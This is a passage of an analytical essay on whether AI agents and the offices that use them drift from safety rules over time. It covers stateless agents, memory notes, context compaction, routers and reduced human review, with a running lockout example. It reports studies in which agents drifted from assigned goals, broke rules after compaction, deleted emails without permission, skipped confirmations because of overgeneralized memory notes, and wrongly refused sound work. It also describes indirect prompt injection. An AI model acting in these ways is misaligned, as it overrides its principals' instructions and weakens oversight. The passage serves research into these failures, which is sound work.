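Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, states the position more broadly. He discusses alignment, meaning how well an AI's goals match what its developers intended, in future systems that could do most human work.

Herd expects companies to add memory to AI agents for economic reasons. A person who could not form new memories might manage simple office tasks with written instructions, but few employers would hire them for work that involves judgment. An agent without memory is similarly limited. It must solve every problem from scratch, which uses computing time, and it may fail at one it solved before. Herd says the technology for memory already exists in limited form. Software can summarize the state of a task, or store past inputs and outputs and retrieve the relevant ones. Developers can also retrain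 a model on what it has learned, but this changes the weights, so the policy is no longer fixed.

He then argues that new beliefs can change how an agent applies its values even if the values stay the same. His example is an agent that is supposed to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. It concludes after some thought that some animals or AIs count as people, and stores this in its memory. Later sessions would read the note and apply the same values very differently. A more ordinary example for the office would be a note that an adjustment of under two minutes is not really "work on a machine". An agent that reads it could approve the crew's request while still believing that it enforces the lockout rule.

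Preventing this is hard, in Herd's view, because the harmful beliefs arrive in the same way as the useful ones. An agent that can learn which folder a report belongs in can also learn a new definition of "work". (Somebody could still review the notes before later agents see them, but that takes away part of the saving.)

Herd offers this mostly as a prediction. When he wrote in April 2025, he knew of no agent with the kind of memory he was worried about, and he thought agents were not yet competent enough to manage such a memory. His evidence that values change in existing systems is anecdotal, such as reports of chatbots that claim to be self-aware and want to survive, and he says he had not studied these reports closely or reproduced them. He also leaves open whether the process would end somewhere predictable or depend on what happened along the way. The theorem about iterated learning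 suggests a predictable end, except where there are sinks. He says researchers could test all this without waiting for better agents, and they have since begun to do so with experiments on agents' notes.

*Stateful Agents*, an essay by the developer of an agent called Strix, describes the same process informally. It says that agents on Moltbook, a social network where agents read and answer each other's posts, developed in different directions despite having the same weights. The essay compares the influences on an agent to gravity. The weights pull it toward a few familiar themes, its owner pulls it toward the owner's interests, and a large supply of unfamiliar information can pull it somewhere else entirely. An agent that is already close to one of these influences notices and stores more of what fits it, which strengthens the pull. In this picture there would be several values of $\mu$,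 and an agent's history would determine which one it approaches. The evidence is a handful of posts that the developer picked out, and human owners may have prompted some of them.

### Whether such an agent is still stateless

The argument for constant behavior assumes that an agent carries nothing from one task to the next. An agent that reads a log of its own decisions does carry something over, so it isn't stateless, and its drift doesn't refute the argument. If an office gives each agent only the prompt and the request, none of the mechanisms described here can make its agents drift.

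Proponents reply that few deployed agents are stateless in this strict sense. Chat software resends the transcript, and ChatGPT also has a memory file that lasts from one conversation to the next. According to a reader who commented on Herd's essay, the model mostly edits this file itself. Waites mentions agents that save files to disk.

This reply depends on the agent having memory that survives between tasks. Many agents keep a transcript during a task and discard it afterwards. They could drift within a long task, but the next one starts afresh, so the crew in month twelve would not face drift built up over earlier tasks. Nobody seems to have counted how many deployed agents have such memory, but Herd's economic argument is a good reason to expect the number to grow.

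Part of the remaining dispute is verbal. Let $h_t$ be the entire history of the office up to request $t$, with every request and every decision. Anyone who knows $h_t$, the starting text and $F$ can work out what the log contains, so there is a single rule

$$\Pi(a \mid h_t) = \pi(a \mid s_t)$$

that gives the probability of each action for each possible history. This rule is fixed by definition. If two offices had exactly the same history, their agents would have the same probabilities. One party can therefore say truthfully that the policy never changed, while the other says just as truthfully that the agent used to refuse this request and now approves it.

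A definition this broad isn't reassuring, though, because it would also cover a model that its developers retrain every night. The weights would count as part of the stored text and the training method as part of $F$, so the overall rule would again be fixed, and no learning system would ever count as changing its policy.

Saying that "the agent" has become lax can also mislead, because it suggests that the model has changed, and an engineer might then waste weeks retraining it. If the model is given the log from month one, it still produces the same probabilities as it did then, whereas a human engineer who has spent a year approving exceptions can't be returned to an earlier state.

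Both parties can accept all of this and still disagree about how much a particular model's decisions depend on the notes it reads, and whether the weights and the prompt pull those decisions toward the written rule or away from it. These are disagreements about the values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$, which only measurements can resolve.

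## The case that an organization drifts while its agents stay the same

An office can become laxer even if none of its agents reads a log of earlier decisions. The office also includes software that assigns requests, crews that write them, managers who decide how much to inspect, and machines and documents left over from earlier work. Any of these can carry effects from one month into the next, even if every agent still answers the same request in the same way.

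Organization theorists have described this kind of change for decades. Their theories are about people, so each one applies to agents without memory only if those agents could do what the theory requires of individuals.

### What the theories require of individuals

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) argue that organizations store the lessons of the past in routines, which include rules, forms, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. Routines are "independent of the individual actors who execute them" and can survive heavy staff turnover. Through routines, newcomers receive the lessons of past events without having to know about the events. Organizations use a routine more after it meets a target and less after it misses one.

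An agent without memory can follow a routine as well as any newcomer, but it can't compare last month's results with a target and change the routine. A person or program elsewhere in the organization has to do that. Levitt and March note that researchers had largely left open how a routine's success leads to more use of it, and a program that counts completed requests would be enough to link the two.

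This learning can go wrong without anyone making an obvious mistake. Levitt and March call learning superstitious when it feels convincing but people misidentify which actions led to which results. This happens easily when almost any routine would succeed. Suppose adjusting a live machine injures someone once in 10,000 times, and a plant makes 100 adjustments a month. Even if its crews never use the lock, the plant has about an 89% chance of a year without injuries, and its managers may well credit whatever they happened to be doing. Levitt and March argue that in an organization that always succeeds, early and fairly arbitrary actions largely determine which routines it commits to.

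*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a working paper that extends one of March's simulations, makes the general point that a well-organized system of actors can learn in situations where individuals alone cannot. This is only partial support for a case in which the individuals can't learn at all, because those in March's simulation do adjust their beliefs.

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives individuals a larger role. Rasmussen describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents can happen. Instructions never cover every detail, so workers try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Workers learn which variations save effort, and managers press for the ones that save money. Both pressures push the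 work away from financial failure and unacceptable workload and toward the limit of acceptable performance.

A stateless agent's behavior varies, because sampled outputs differ from one run to the next, but the agent can't retain the variations that work well. If it finds a quicker way to fill in a form on Tuesday, it is no more likely to use it on Wednesday. The migration that Rasmussen describes would therefore need someone else to remember what worked, such as a crew that notices which wording gets approval or a manager who copies the quicker method into the prompt.

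The rest of Rasmussen's account does not depend on individuals having memory. He attributes several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge, to systematic migration under cost pressure rather than to a coincidence of independent errors. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers made the ferry less stable, while time pressure and a transfer to another harbor contributed to a change in how it docked. The people responsible worked in different parts of the business, and each was trying to cut costs without seeing the whole.

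Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defense, so a breach of one layer has no visible effect and layers can decay unnoticed. Whether one person's action is safe then depends on what other people have done to the remaining layers. For example, an agent that approves short adjustments because it assumes an electrician checks the breaker every morning will keep approving them after the electrician stops. This resembles the concept drift that Babic and colleagues warned about, except that here the organization itself has changed which answer is right.

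*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift toward the boundary under pressure for better performance. This is good evidence that the account is coherent, but weaker evidence about real organizations, because the modelers built the pressure into the simulation.

Snook's theory puts the most weight on individual experience. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Snook concluded that everyone had behaved just as theory would predict. He explained the accident partly by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

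*Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's account of how this happens. Designers write rules for the worst case, with many steps that depend on other units. People follow the rules at first, but they learn from experience that much of the procedure is unnecessary on an ordinary day. Each unit then adapts the procedure to its own situation, and every day without an incident strengthens the new habit. Eventually a rare event forces the units to rely on each other. Each assumes the others still follow the written rules, even though it often doesn't itself, and the system fails.

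A memoryless agent would not develop the habit, because it gains no experience of which steps are useless. It is as likely to carry out a tedious check on the three-hundredth day as on the first. But it could easily make the fatal assumption. If it reads in its prompt that the night shift follows the written procedure, it will rely on this indefinitely, whereas a human colleague might hear over lunch that the night shift stopped following it months ago. An office that replaced half its staff with agents might therefore drift more slowly and still be worse prepared for the rare event.

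Paparone and Topic (2015), in *Practical drift and logistics policy*, emphasize a part of Snook's account that is closer to the situation of agents. Military units rotated in and out of the region while dozens of local adjustments moved the air-traffic rules away from their original purpose. Replacing the people didn't undo the adjustments, and starting a fresh agent for every request wouldn't either if the adjustments were in the rules it received.

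### Which agents get the work

The simplest way for an organization to drift with constant agents is to change how much work each one gets. Suppose the office runs two kinds of agent, perhaps because it rents models from two companies. The strict agents approve 2% of risky requests and the lenient ones approve 10%. At first the lenient agents handle a tenth of the work, so the office as a whole approves

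$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

of risky requests.

A program called a router assigns each request to an agent, and its designers have set it to favor agents that finish quickly. An approval takes one line, while a refusal needs reasons and often leads to an appeal, so the lenient agents finish sooner. Suppose that as a result the odds that a request goes to a lenient agent grow by a factor of 1.5 every month. The odds start at 1 to 9, so after $t$ months the lenient agents' share of the work is

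$$q_t = \frac{1.5^{\,t}}{9 + 1.5^{\,t}},$$

and the office approves $2\% + 8\% \times q_t$ of risky requests.

| Month | Share handled by lenient agents | Risky requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 27% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 56% | 6.5% |
| 9 | 81% | 8.5% |
| 12 | 94% | 9.5% |

The office's behavior passes the tests for gradual drift because the requests are the same, the rate only rises, and each month's odds build on those of the month before. Yet all four premises of the no-drift argument can hold for every agent. The weights and prompts are fixed, and no agent remembers anything. If the router picks requests at random, each agent also gets the same mix of requests as before, only in larger or smaller numbers. The memory is in the router's table of odds, which no agent reads.

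The managers probably wouldn't notice. If ten risky requests arrive each month, wrong approvals go from about one every three and a half months to about one a month, while the average request takes less and less time. The router could also take wrong approvals into account, but somebody would first have to find them, and there are too few to compare agents reliably.

The factor of 1.5 is made up, and the speed of the drift depends heavily on it. With a factor of 1.1, the office would approve only about 4.1% of risky requests after a year. The approval rate also can't rise above 10%, which is the rate of the most lenient agents. If all the agents are identical, the router has no effect on the rate.

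If the office keeps adding new agents, the limit on how lenient it can become can rise. An engineer might try a new prompt every month and use the router to assign more work to some prompts than others. Levitt and March distinguish theories of learning from theories of selection, in which the individual forms don't change but some survive better than others. This office would be an example of selection. No agent would become more lenient, but after several rounds the typical agent could be more lenient than any the office started with.

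### Which requests arrive

Crews and managers remember how earlier requests turned out, and they decide what the agents see. Suppose crews want to make 100 short adjustments a month without the lock, and must ask an agent each time. The agents approve 10%, so crews make ten adjustments on live machines. Nobody gets hurt, and each month the managers exempt another 5% of the jobs that still need review, starting with the most routine. The crews do all the exempt jobs without the lock.

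After a year, 54 of the 100 jobs each month still go to the agents, who approve about five. The other 46 need no approval, so crews now make about 51 adjustments a month on live machines instead of ten. The agents' records look better than before, though, because the approval rate is still 10% and the number of approvals has halved.

If the consequences of earlier decisions change the mix of requests, the organization as a whole has drifted, but the change is still no reason to blame the agents.

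Crews can also change what they ask for. A crew whose twenty-minute job is refused may learn to submit it as ten two-minute jobs. This is the search for less effort that Rasmussen describes. Only the crew remembers earlier requests, and the agent contributes only by being predictable. A human supervisor who received all ten requests in one morning would probably become suspicious, but an agent that sees them one at a time has no reason to.

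### What managers tolerate

Managers may also check the agents' work less and less. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies are doing this with AI. Rehberger says companies let a language model's output trigger actions with real consequences, even though the output is unreliable. A model doesn't always follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in a document or web page that it reads (indirect prompt injection). Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies gradually lower their guard or stop having people check, reasoning that "it worked last time". In Rehberger's view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

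A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of an agent's actions has a 1% chance of causing harm, a run of 300 harmless actions still happens about 5% of the time. If nobody has yet tried to attack the system, a clean record gives almost no evidence of what an attack would do.

The record may also be clean because reviewers catch most of the mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of its actions, and human reviewers check every action and catch 95% of the mistakes. Uncaught mistakes then make up 0.1% of all actions. The managers see few problems and cut the share of actions under review by a tenth each month. After a year, reviewers check only 28% of actions, and uncaught mistakes make up about 1.5% of all actions. That is about fifteen times the original rate, though the agent's own error rate is still 2%.

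However, a company can have good reasons to check less. If its reviewers have examined 10,000 outputs and recorded how many were wrong, they have measured the agent's error rate. Because the agent is frozen, the measurement remains useful as long as the requests are similar, which nobody could assume of a human employee. Rehberger's criticism applies to companies that instead count months without an accident, since that count depends on the reviewers and luck as well as the agent. Even careful measurements don't cover attacks that begin later.

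It is unclear how many companies behave this way. Rehberger reports what he has seen in the industry and gives no figures in the passage Willison quotes. *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, an opinion piece, describes a similar slide among programmers. They start by using a model to complete lines of code, then let agents write the code but promise to review all of it, and eventually hardly review it. This is also one person's impression, and some of the programmers may have reviewed less because they had switched to better models.

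Willison had been wondering whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. If he is right to worry, the feedback that should correct the managers arrives late. Levitt and March make a similar point about rare events with serious consequences. Organizations have few of them to learn from, and disputes over liability make it harder to agree on what went wrong.

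### Work that later agents take as given

The results of the agents' earlier decisions also persist. Suppose an agent approves a bypass switch on one machine for a single repair, and the fitters leave it in place. A month later, a crew asks to use it. An agent that would have refused to install a bypass for routine work may well let the crew use one that is already there. Another crew then asks for the same switch on the neighboring machine, so that both machines work the same way.

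Each of these requests is different, so the agents may be applying the same standard to all of them. But the plant has changed how it does the job. In the first month crews locked the machine to adjust it, and now they flip a switch.

In software, an early agent might write a function that skips a permission check, and later agents would call it because the rest of the code does. Levitt and March describe a "competency trap", in which an organization does well enough with an inferior procedure that it keeps using it, and never gets enough practice with a better one to make switching worthwhile. A frozen agent doesn't improve with practice, but the code can create the same trap, because every new piece of code that relies on the function makes it harder to replace. Tickets and contracts can have a similar effect if agents copy the wording of the last one.

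This channel overlaps with the case in which agents read their own past output, because code and contracts reach later agents as text in their context. The difference is mostly practical, in that an engineer can delete the log an office's agents consult without stopping the work, but the office's products are harder to delete. Clearing the memory and restoring the original prompt would leave those products in place, including the switch on the machine.

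Paparone and Topic suggest linking every rule electronically to a record of why somebody introduced it. Levitt and March mention declaring that an exception doesn't count as a precedent as another protection. Both could help agents more than people, since an agent has no older colleague to ask. But they work only if the record or declaration reaches the agent that needs it. The crew that asks to use the existing bypass may not know it was meant for a single repair.

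### Whether this is drift by the agents

Someone who believes that stateless agents cannot drift can accept all of this but reply that it describes changes in management. The managers cut the inspections, the engineers told the router to favor speed, and the fitters left the switch in. On this view, those people are responsible for the drift, rather than the agents.

As a point about agents, the objection is right. It also has practical value, because the remedy in each case is to change the router, the exemptions, the inspections or the machine. (Agents might also influence each other directly, but that is a separate question, which experiments with groups of agents address.)

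The argument is that normalization of deviance was always a claim about organizations. Vaughan concluded that NASA as an organization caused the *Challenger* decision, and Willison describes the concept as something that happens to organizations when they get away with relaxing their standards. In Snook's case, two years of investigation found no individual to blame. These classic cases were not meant to show that an individual had changed, so finding a changed agent should not be required before accepting that an office has drifted.

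The reply is right about organizations, although the no-drift argument applies to them too. If no part of the office carried anything over, including its router, managers, crews, files and machines, the office itself would be a fixed policy and could not drift. Every real office carries something over, so making the agents stateless removes only one of the places where the past can accumulate.

Constant agents limit how far some kinds of drift can go. The office can't become more lenient than its most lenient agent, no matter how the router shifts the work, and the rate of harmful mistakes can't rise above the agent's own 2%, no matter how far managers cut back on review. In an office of people, the reviewers and the staff might relax together, and then neither limit would hold. Constant agents set no such limit when managers exempt jobs from review or when old work changes what counts as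 normal.

A monthly audit with the same test requests would find nothing wrong in any of these examples. To detect the drift, the office would have to count how many adjustments crews make without the lock, including those no agent was asked about.

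## Does behavior shift as the context of a single task grows?

An agent that keeps nothing between tasks still builds up a record within each one. Suppose the office sends a whole day's requests through a single session. By the hundredth request, the context holds the 99 earlier requests and their answers. This creates the same feedback loop within one session that a log creates across tasks.

### Three ways a long transcript could change behavior

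The agent may imitate its own earlier decisions, because training teaches a language model to continue text in the way it has been going. After forty requests that each led to an approval, another approval is likely, even if the prompt favors a denial.

The prompt also becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. A prompt of 500 tokens is half of a 1,000-token context but only about 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. This need not make it less influential. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to one. If each of $n$ prompt tokens gets $e^m$ times the weight of each of $N$ other tokens, the prompt's share of the attention is

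$$\frac{n\,e^m}{n\,e^m + N}.$$

With 500 prompt tokens and 100,000 others, the share is 0.5% if $m = 0$ but 43% if $m = 5$. A real model computes many such sets of weights, so we can only find out by experiment whether a prompt's influence fades.

Finally, compaction may omit the lockout rule from its summary of the transcript. The agent would then lose the rule all at once, whereas imitation and dilution could change its behavior gradually.

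### Copying what the transcript shows

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each step was a trading quarter, and the agent received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal but no orders to change. The drift score, which runs from 0 (no drift) to 1, compares the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal to the same share for an agent under no pressure.

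After 30 quarters, agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. All four models did worse after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, and even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, its only lapse was keeping a few stocks it should have sold. In these failures the agent's behavior stayed the same while the task changed, so they don't fit the definition of gradual drift well. They resemble an office agent that keeps approving short adjustments after the prompt has told it to stop at noon.

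To test for imitation, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had written in the profit phase with random strings. An agent that only copied the transcript would write gibberish and fail to trade. Drift scores rose with the number of gibberish examples, and the models that had drifted most earlier tended to do worst in this test. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence only suggestive.

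In the follow-up paper *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from small fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters. They then gave each model the transcript of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt.

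All of this inherited drift came from a single transcript, and the effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. But the comparison shows that a model with the same weights and prompt can behave well or badly depending on the history in its context. It doesn't show that these models would drift on their own, because when left alone they wrote transcripts with nothing bad to copy. An agent can depend heavily on its past output and still be stable, as long as that output is good.

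Imitating its own past actions can even help an agent keep a rule, since an agent that has refused 99 requests has 99 examples of refusing. Arike and colleagues suggest that this is how agents kept to a goal that never changed. The same imitation becomes a problem when someone changes the rule. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profits for 15 quarters and then rewrote the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before it acts usually did too.

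### Length or content

In this simulation, at least, the content of the transcript affected drift more than its length did. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. If dilution caused the drift, any text of that length should have the same effect, but drift was much lower than with the real transcript on every measure except Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks.

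Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them debate or read, and asked the question again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. The other model's arguments were meant to change those beliefs, so the reading tests are a better comparison for unintended drift. After reading political books and other long texts, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%.

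Chance variation between repeated surveys can't account for much of GPT-5's shift, since the model changed only 1.7% of its answers to the same survey after a web research task. Geng and colleagues compared the full context with an empty one rather than with filler, so their design doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the answers moved toward the politics of whatever the model had read, which length alone wouldn't explain. On a smaller set of questions, Grok 4's shift after reading conservative texts stayed at 90% when the researchers hid the 200 sentences most relevant to the questions. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than particular facts in it.

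Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful control for length in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 long sessions, most of them programming work, and tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect what came later. To control for length, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an AI assistant, which would typically deny having a favorite.

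For 17 of the 23 models, the average score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5's score was 0.83 points lower, while Claude Opus 4.1's was almost the same. When the researchers extended the tests in September 2026, Claude Opus 5's score was 1.20 points lower and GPT-6's barely differed, so newer models aren't always steadier.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge put the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.165 points, but five judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. The answers also concern tone and preferences, so a model that says it likes Python has not necessarily become more likely to break a safety rule. However, some Claude models more often violated an instruction to reply with a single command and nothing else, which can be detected without a judge.

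Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects changed the models' answers about as much as the original session did. The models seem to respond to having read a lot of programming work, regardless of what happened in it. This does not fit gradual drift well, because in gradual drift each change depends on the particular changes before it.

### Slope or jump

A drift score can rise steadily even when the agent's behavior changed all at once. The score that Arike and colleagues used averages over every quarter so far. Suppose an agent invests correctly for ten quarters and wrongly for the next twenty, with the same budget each quarter. Its score is 0 after ten quarters, 0.5 after twenty and 0.67 after thirty, though its behavior changed only once. Menon and colleagues avoided this problem by switching to a score based on what the agent currently holds. In their test with the rewritten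 prompt, agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely.

Geng and colleagues found that under persuasion, models' stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then leveled off, while their choices of action kept shifting as the conversation went on. When models read conservative texts, the shift generally grew as they went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, a shift either came early or didn't come. The growing shift with conservative texts is the best evidence of gradual drift in their data, but it rests on only two texts, which they chose because those had already produced visible changes.

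In the *ContextEcho* sessions, the change came early. The gap between real sessions and filler was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, then shrank slightly. Ding and colleagues looked more closely at the start of one session and found that some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps. A user who compared only the first and thousandth answers might assume that the difference had built up over the whole session.

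One study does report a difference between successful and failed runs that emerges late and then grows. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analyzed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each tried 108 office and programming tasks three times, and concentrated on the 515 cases where a model succeeded at a task on some tries and failed on others. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by related models. Overlap with this path, on a scale from 0 to 1, was nearly the same in successful and failed runs for the first half of the run. It was higher in successful runs by 0.015 at the three-quarter mark and by 0.039 at the end. Adjusting for run length reduced Lee's main estimate of the difference by only about 12%.

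Lee also found that one tool call off the usual path raised the chance that the next call would be off it too by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. Gradual drift requires this kind of dependence on earlier steps, but here it fades quickly. In the equation for drift that levels off, it corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.23, so only about 1% of the effect remains three calls later. By itself, this effect would make the share of off-path calls settle at about 23% within a few calls, so something else must explain why the runs separate only in the second half.

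A failed run may often stop before it reaches the last tools the task needs, which would lower its overlap mainly at the end. A difficult stretch of a task might also require several unusual tools in a row, without one call causing the next. Lee acknowledges that the data are observational and can't rule out a hidden common cause. Because the steps of a task differ, a change between the third call and the thirtieth may not reflect a change in how the agent handles the same request.

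### What compaction leaves out

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then routine work, then a request that would break the rule. While the rule was still in the context, the seven models never broke it in 189 episodes. After the context was compacted once, they broke it in 30% of another 189. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke it 59% of the time, while GLM-5.1 never did. When given no rule, the models took the same kind of action 47% of the time.

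Chen ran further tests on GLM-5.1 to separate the effect of length from that of content. The model never broke the rule when it read the full transcript of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it read a summary that omitted the rule, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. The missing rule therefore caused the violations. Chen also cites a study by Gamage, who found that agents increasingly violate prohibitions as a conversation gets longer and attributes this to diluted attention. Chen's test is weak evidence about dilution at 100,000 tokens because its transcript was so short.

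Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much the same thing with a different task. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 in which the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the violations from 30 to 13. The remaining violations suggest that summaries can also mislead the agent in other ways. In one session, for example, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

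Length matters here indirectly, because a summary of roughly constant size has to leave out more of a longer transcript. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues used, summaries kept about 90% of such instructions when the transcript was 10,000 tokens long, and fewer as it grew toward 100,000. *ContextEcho* found that compaction made almost no difference to an assistant's tone, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. The findings are compatible, because a summary of programming work still reads like programming work even if it has lost an instruction.

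The effect also depends on the kind of rule and its place in the context. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. An office agent might therefore still object to work on a live machine after losing the office's own limits on exceptions. Chen found no increase when the rule was in the system message, which the harness did not compact, and an increase of 50 points when it was an ordinary user message. Pinning the rule so that it returns after each compaction, as Waites recommends, brought violations down to 0% and used about 47 tokens. Keeping rules in a file might also help, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that compaction keeps what an agent can reread from disk and drops some of the rules it can't.

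When Chen compacted the same history repeatedly, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Sudden losses of the rule can produce a steady rise like this across sessions. If each compaction has a 30% chance of dropping the rule, 30% of sessions will have lost it after one round, 51% after two, 66% after three and 76% after four. Within any one session, the rule is there until a compaction removes it. The loss doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved, since an agent that refused every forbidden request could lose the rule just as easily. By the definition of gradual drift, this is a step change at an unpredictable time.

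A rule could also weaken gradually over successive summaries. One summary might turn "never" into "avoid", and the next might turn "avoid" into "prefer not to". Chen's measure records only whether the rule survived, so it would probably miss this.

### What happens when the session ends

Those who think a fixed policy can drift can point out that nobody changed the weights or the prompt in the trading simulation, and yet agents that began by following their goal ended up investing against it. Their opponents can reply that this drift ends with the session. For the office, the practical question is therefore how long a session lasts. If it opens a new one for each request, none of the three mechanisms has time to work. If it keeps one open and compacts it whenever the window fills up, a "single task" could last all year. (Notes that outlive the session raise a separate question.)

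It is still unclear whether an agent's earlier decisions push its later ones further in the same direction. The copying method from *ContextEcho* could answer this if researchers asked about rules instead of tone. They would copy a long office session at a dozen points and send each copy the crew's request to skip the lock. They would repeat this with filler of equal length in place of the transcript, and again with the agent's approvals in the transcript rewritten as refusals. To reliably tell a 10% approval rate from a 20% one, they would need about 200 answers for each version at each point.

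If approvals rose steadily with the real transcript but not with the other two, the agent would be drifting by imitating itself. If they rose with all three, dilution would be the more likely cause. If approvals differed from the filler condition at the first point and the gap never grew, the result would match what *ContextEcho* found for tone. The researchers would also have to plot each session separately, because if sessions lost the rule at different compactions, their average would look like gradual drift.

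## Do notes and shared memory carry exceptions into later sessions?

A transcript usually disappears when its session ends, so the next agent sees only what somebody wrote down. Many harnesses now let agents write these notes themselves. Suppose a foreman asks an office agent to delete last month's shift rota. The agent asks whether he is sure, he tells it to stop checking, and it deletes the file and notes his preference in the memory store. The next morning, a new agent with the same weights and prompt reads that note and then receives the crew's request to skip the lock. If every agent in the office loads the same note, the foreman's remark about a rota affects every crew.

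### From a small chore to a payment run

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran a closely similar experiment. They gave agents 20 minor programming chores, such as deleting a to-do file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with one of six phrases like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. A fresh session of the same model then read the note and was given one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of them, an agent that looked around would find a reason to ask the user before continuing. In the other 100, no user was available, and the agent could discover the problem only by making an optional check.

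Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary question or check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the set of tasks, and Opus in 35% to 58%. In one example, Sonnet had deleted some benchmark results and noted that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions. A later user asked it to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet applied them in all ten tries, whereas without the note it stopped to ask about the account every time.

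The notes came only from programming chores, but they had about the same effect on everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. They also outweighed the prompt, which told the agents in every session to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted. A fixed prompt is part of what pulls behavior back toward the rule in the equation for drift that levels off, but here one sentence in a memory file overcame most of that pull. Adding about 1,200 characters of unrelated facts about the user changed the rates by at most five percentage points.

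Newer models were less susceptible. On the tasks where the agent should have asked the user, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate from about 1% to 16% and Fable 5's from about 1% to 5%. Part of the effect may also come from the instructions. Liang and colleagues told the agent to keep a note about the user to help in future sessions, which encourages it to write a lasting rule. Asking only for a record of what happened might produce narrower notes.

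Notes can also make an agent stricter. Some users complained that lenient feedback had let their errors through, and Opus 4.7 noted the complaints. In later sessions it wrongly reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Office agents that had noted a foreman's anger about a near miss might therefore start refusing harmless requests.

### Too broad in the writing or in the reading

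The foreman's remark could go wrong at two points. The first agent might write "he doesn't want to confirm anything", which is more than he said. Or it might write down exactly what happened, and the second agent might conclude from an accurate record that it needn't ask about the lock either. Liang and colleagues define the difference with sets of situations. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original session $H$ justifies the permission, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory $m$ covers as worded. The agent has overgeneralized in writing if

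$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset,$$

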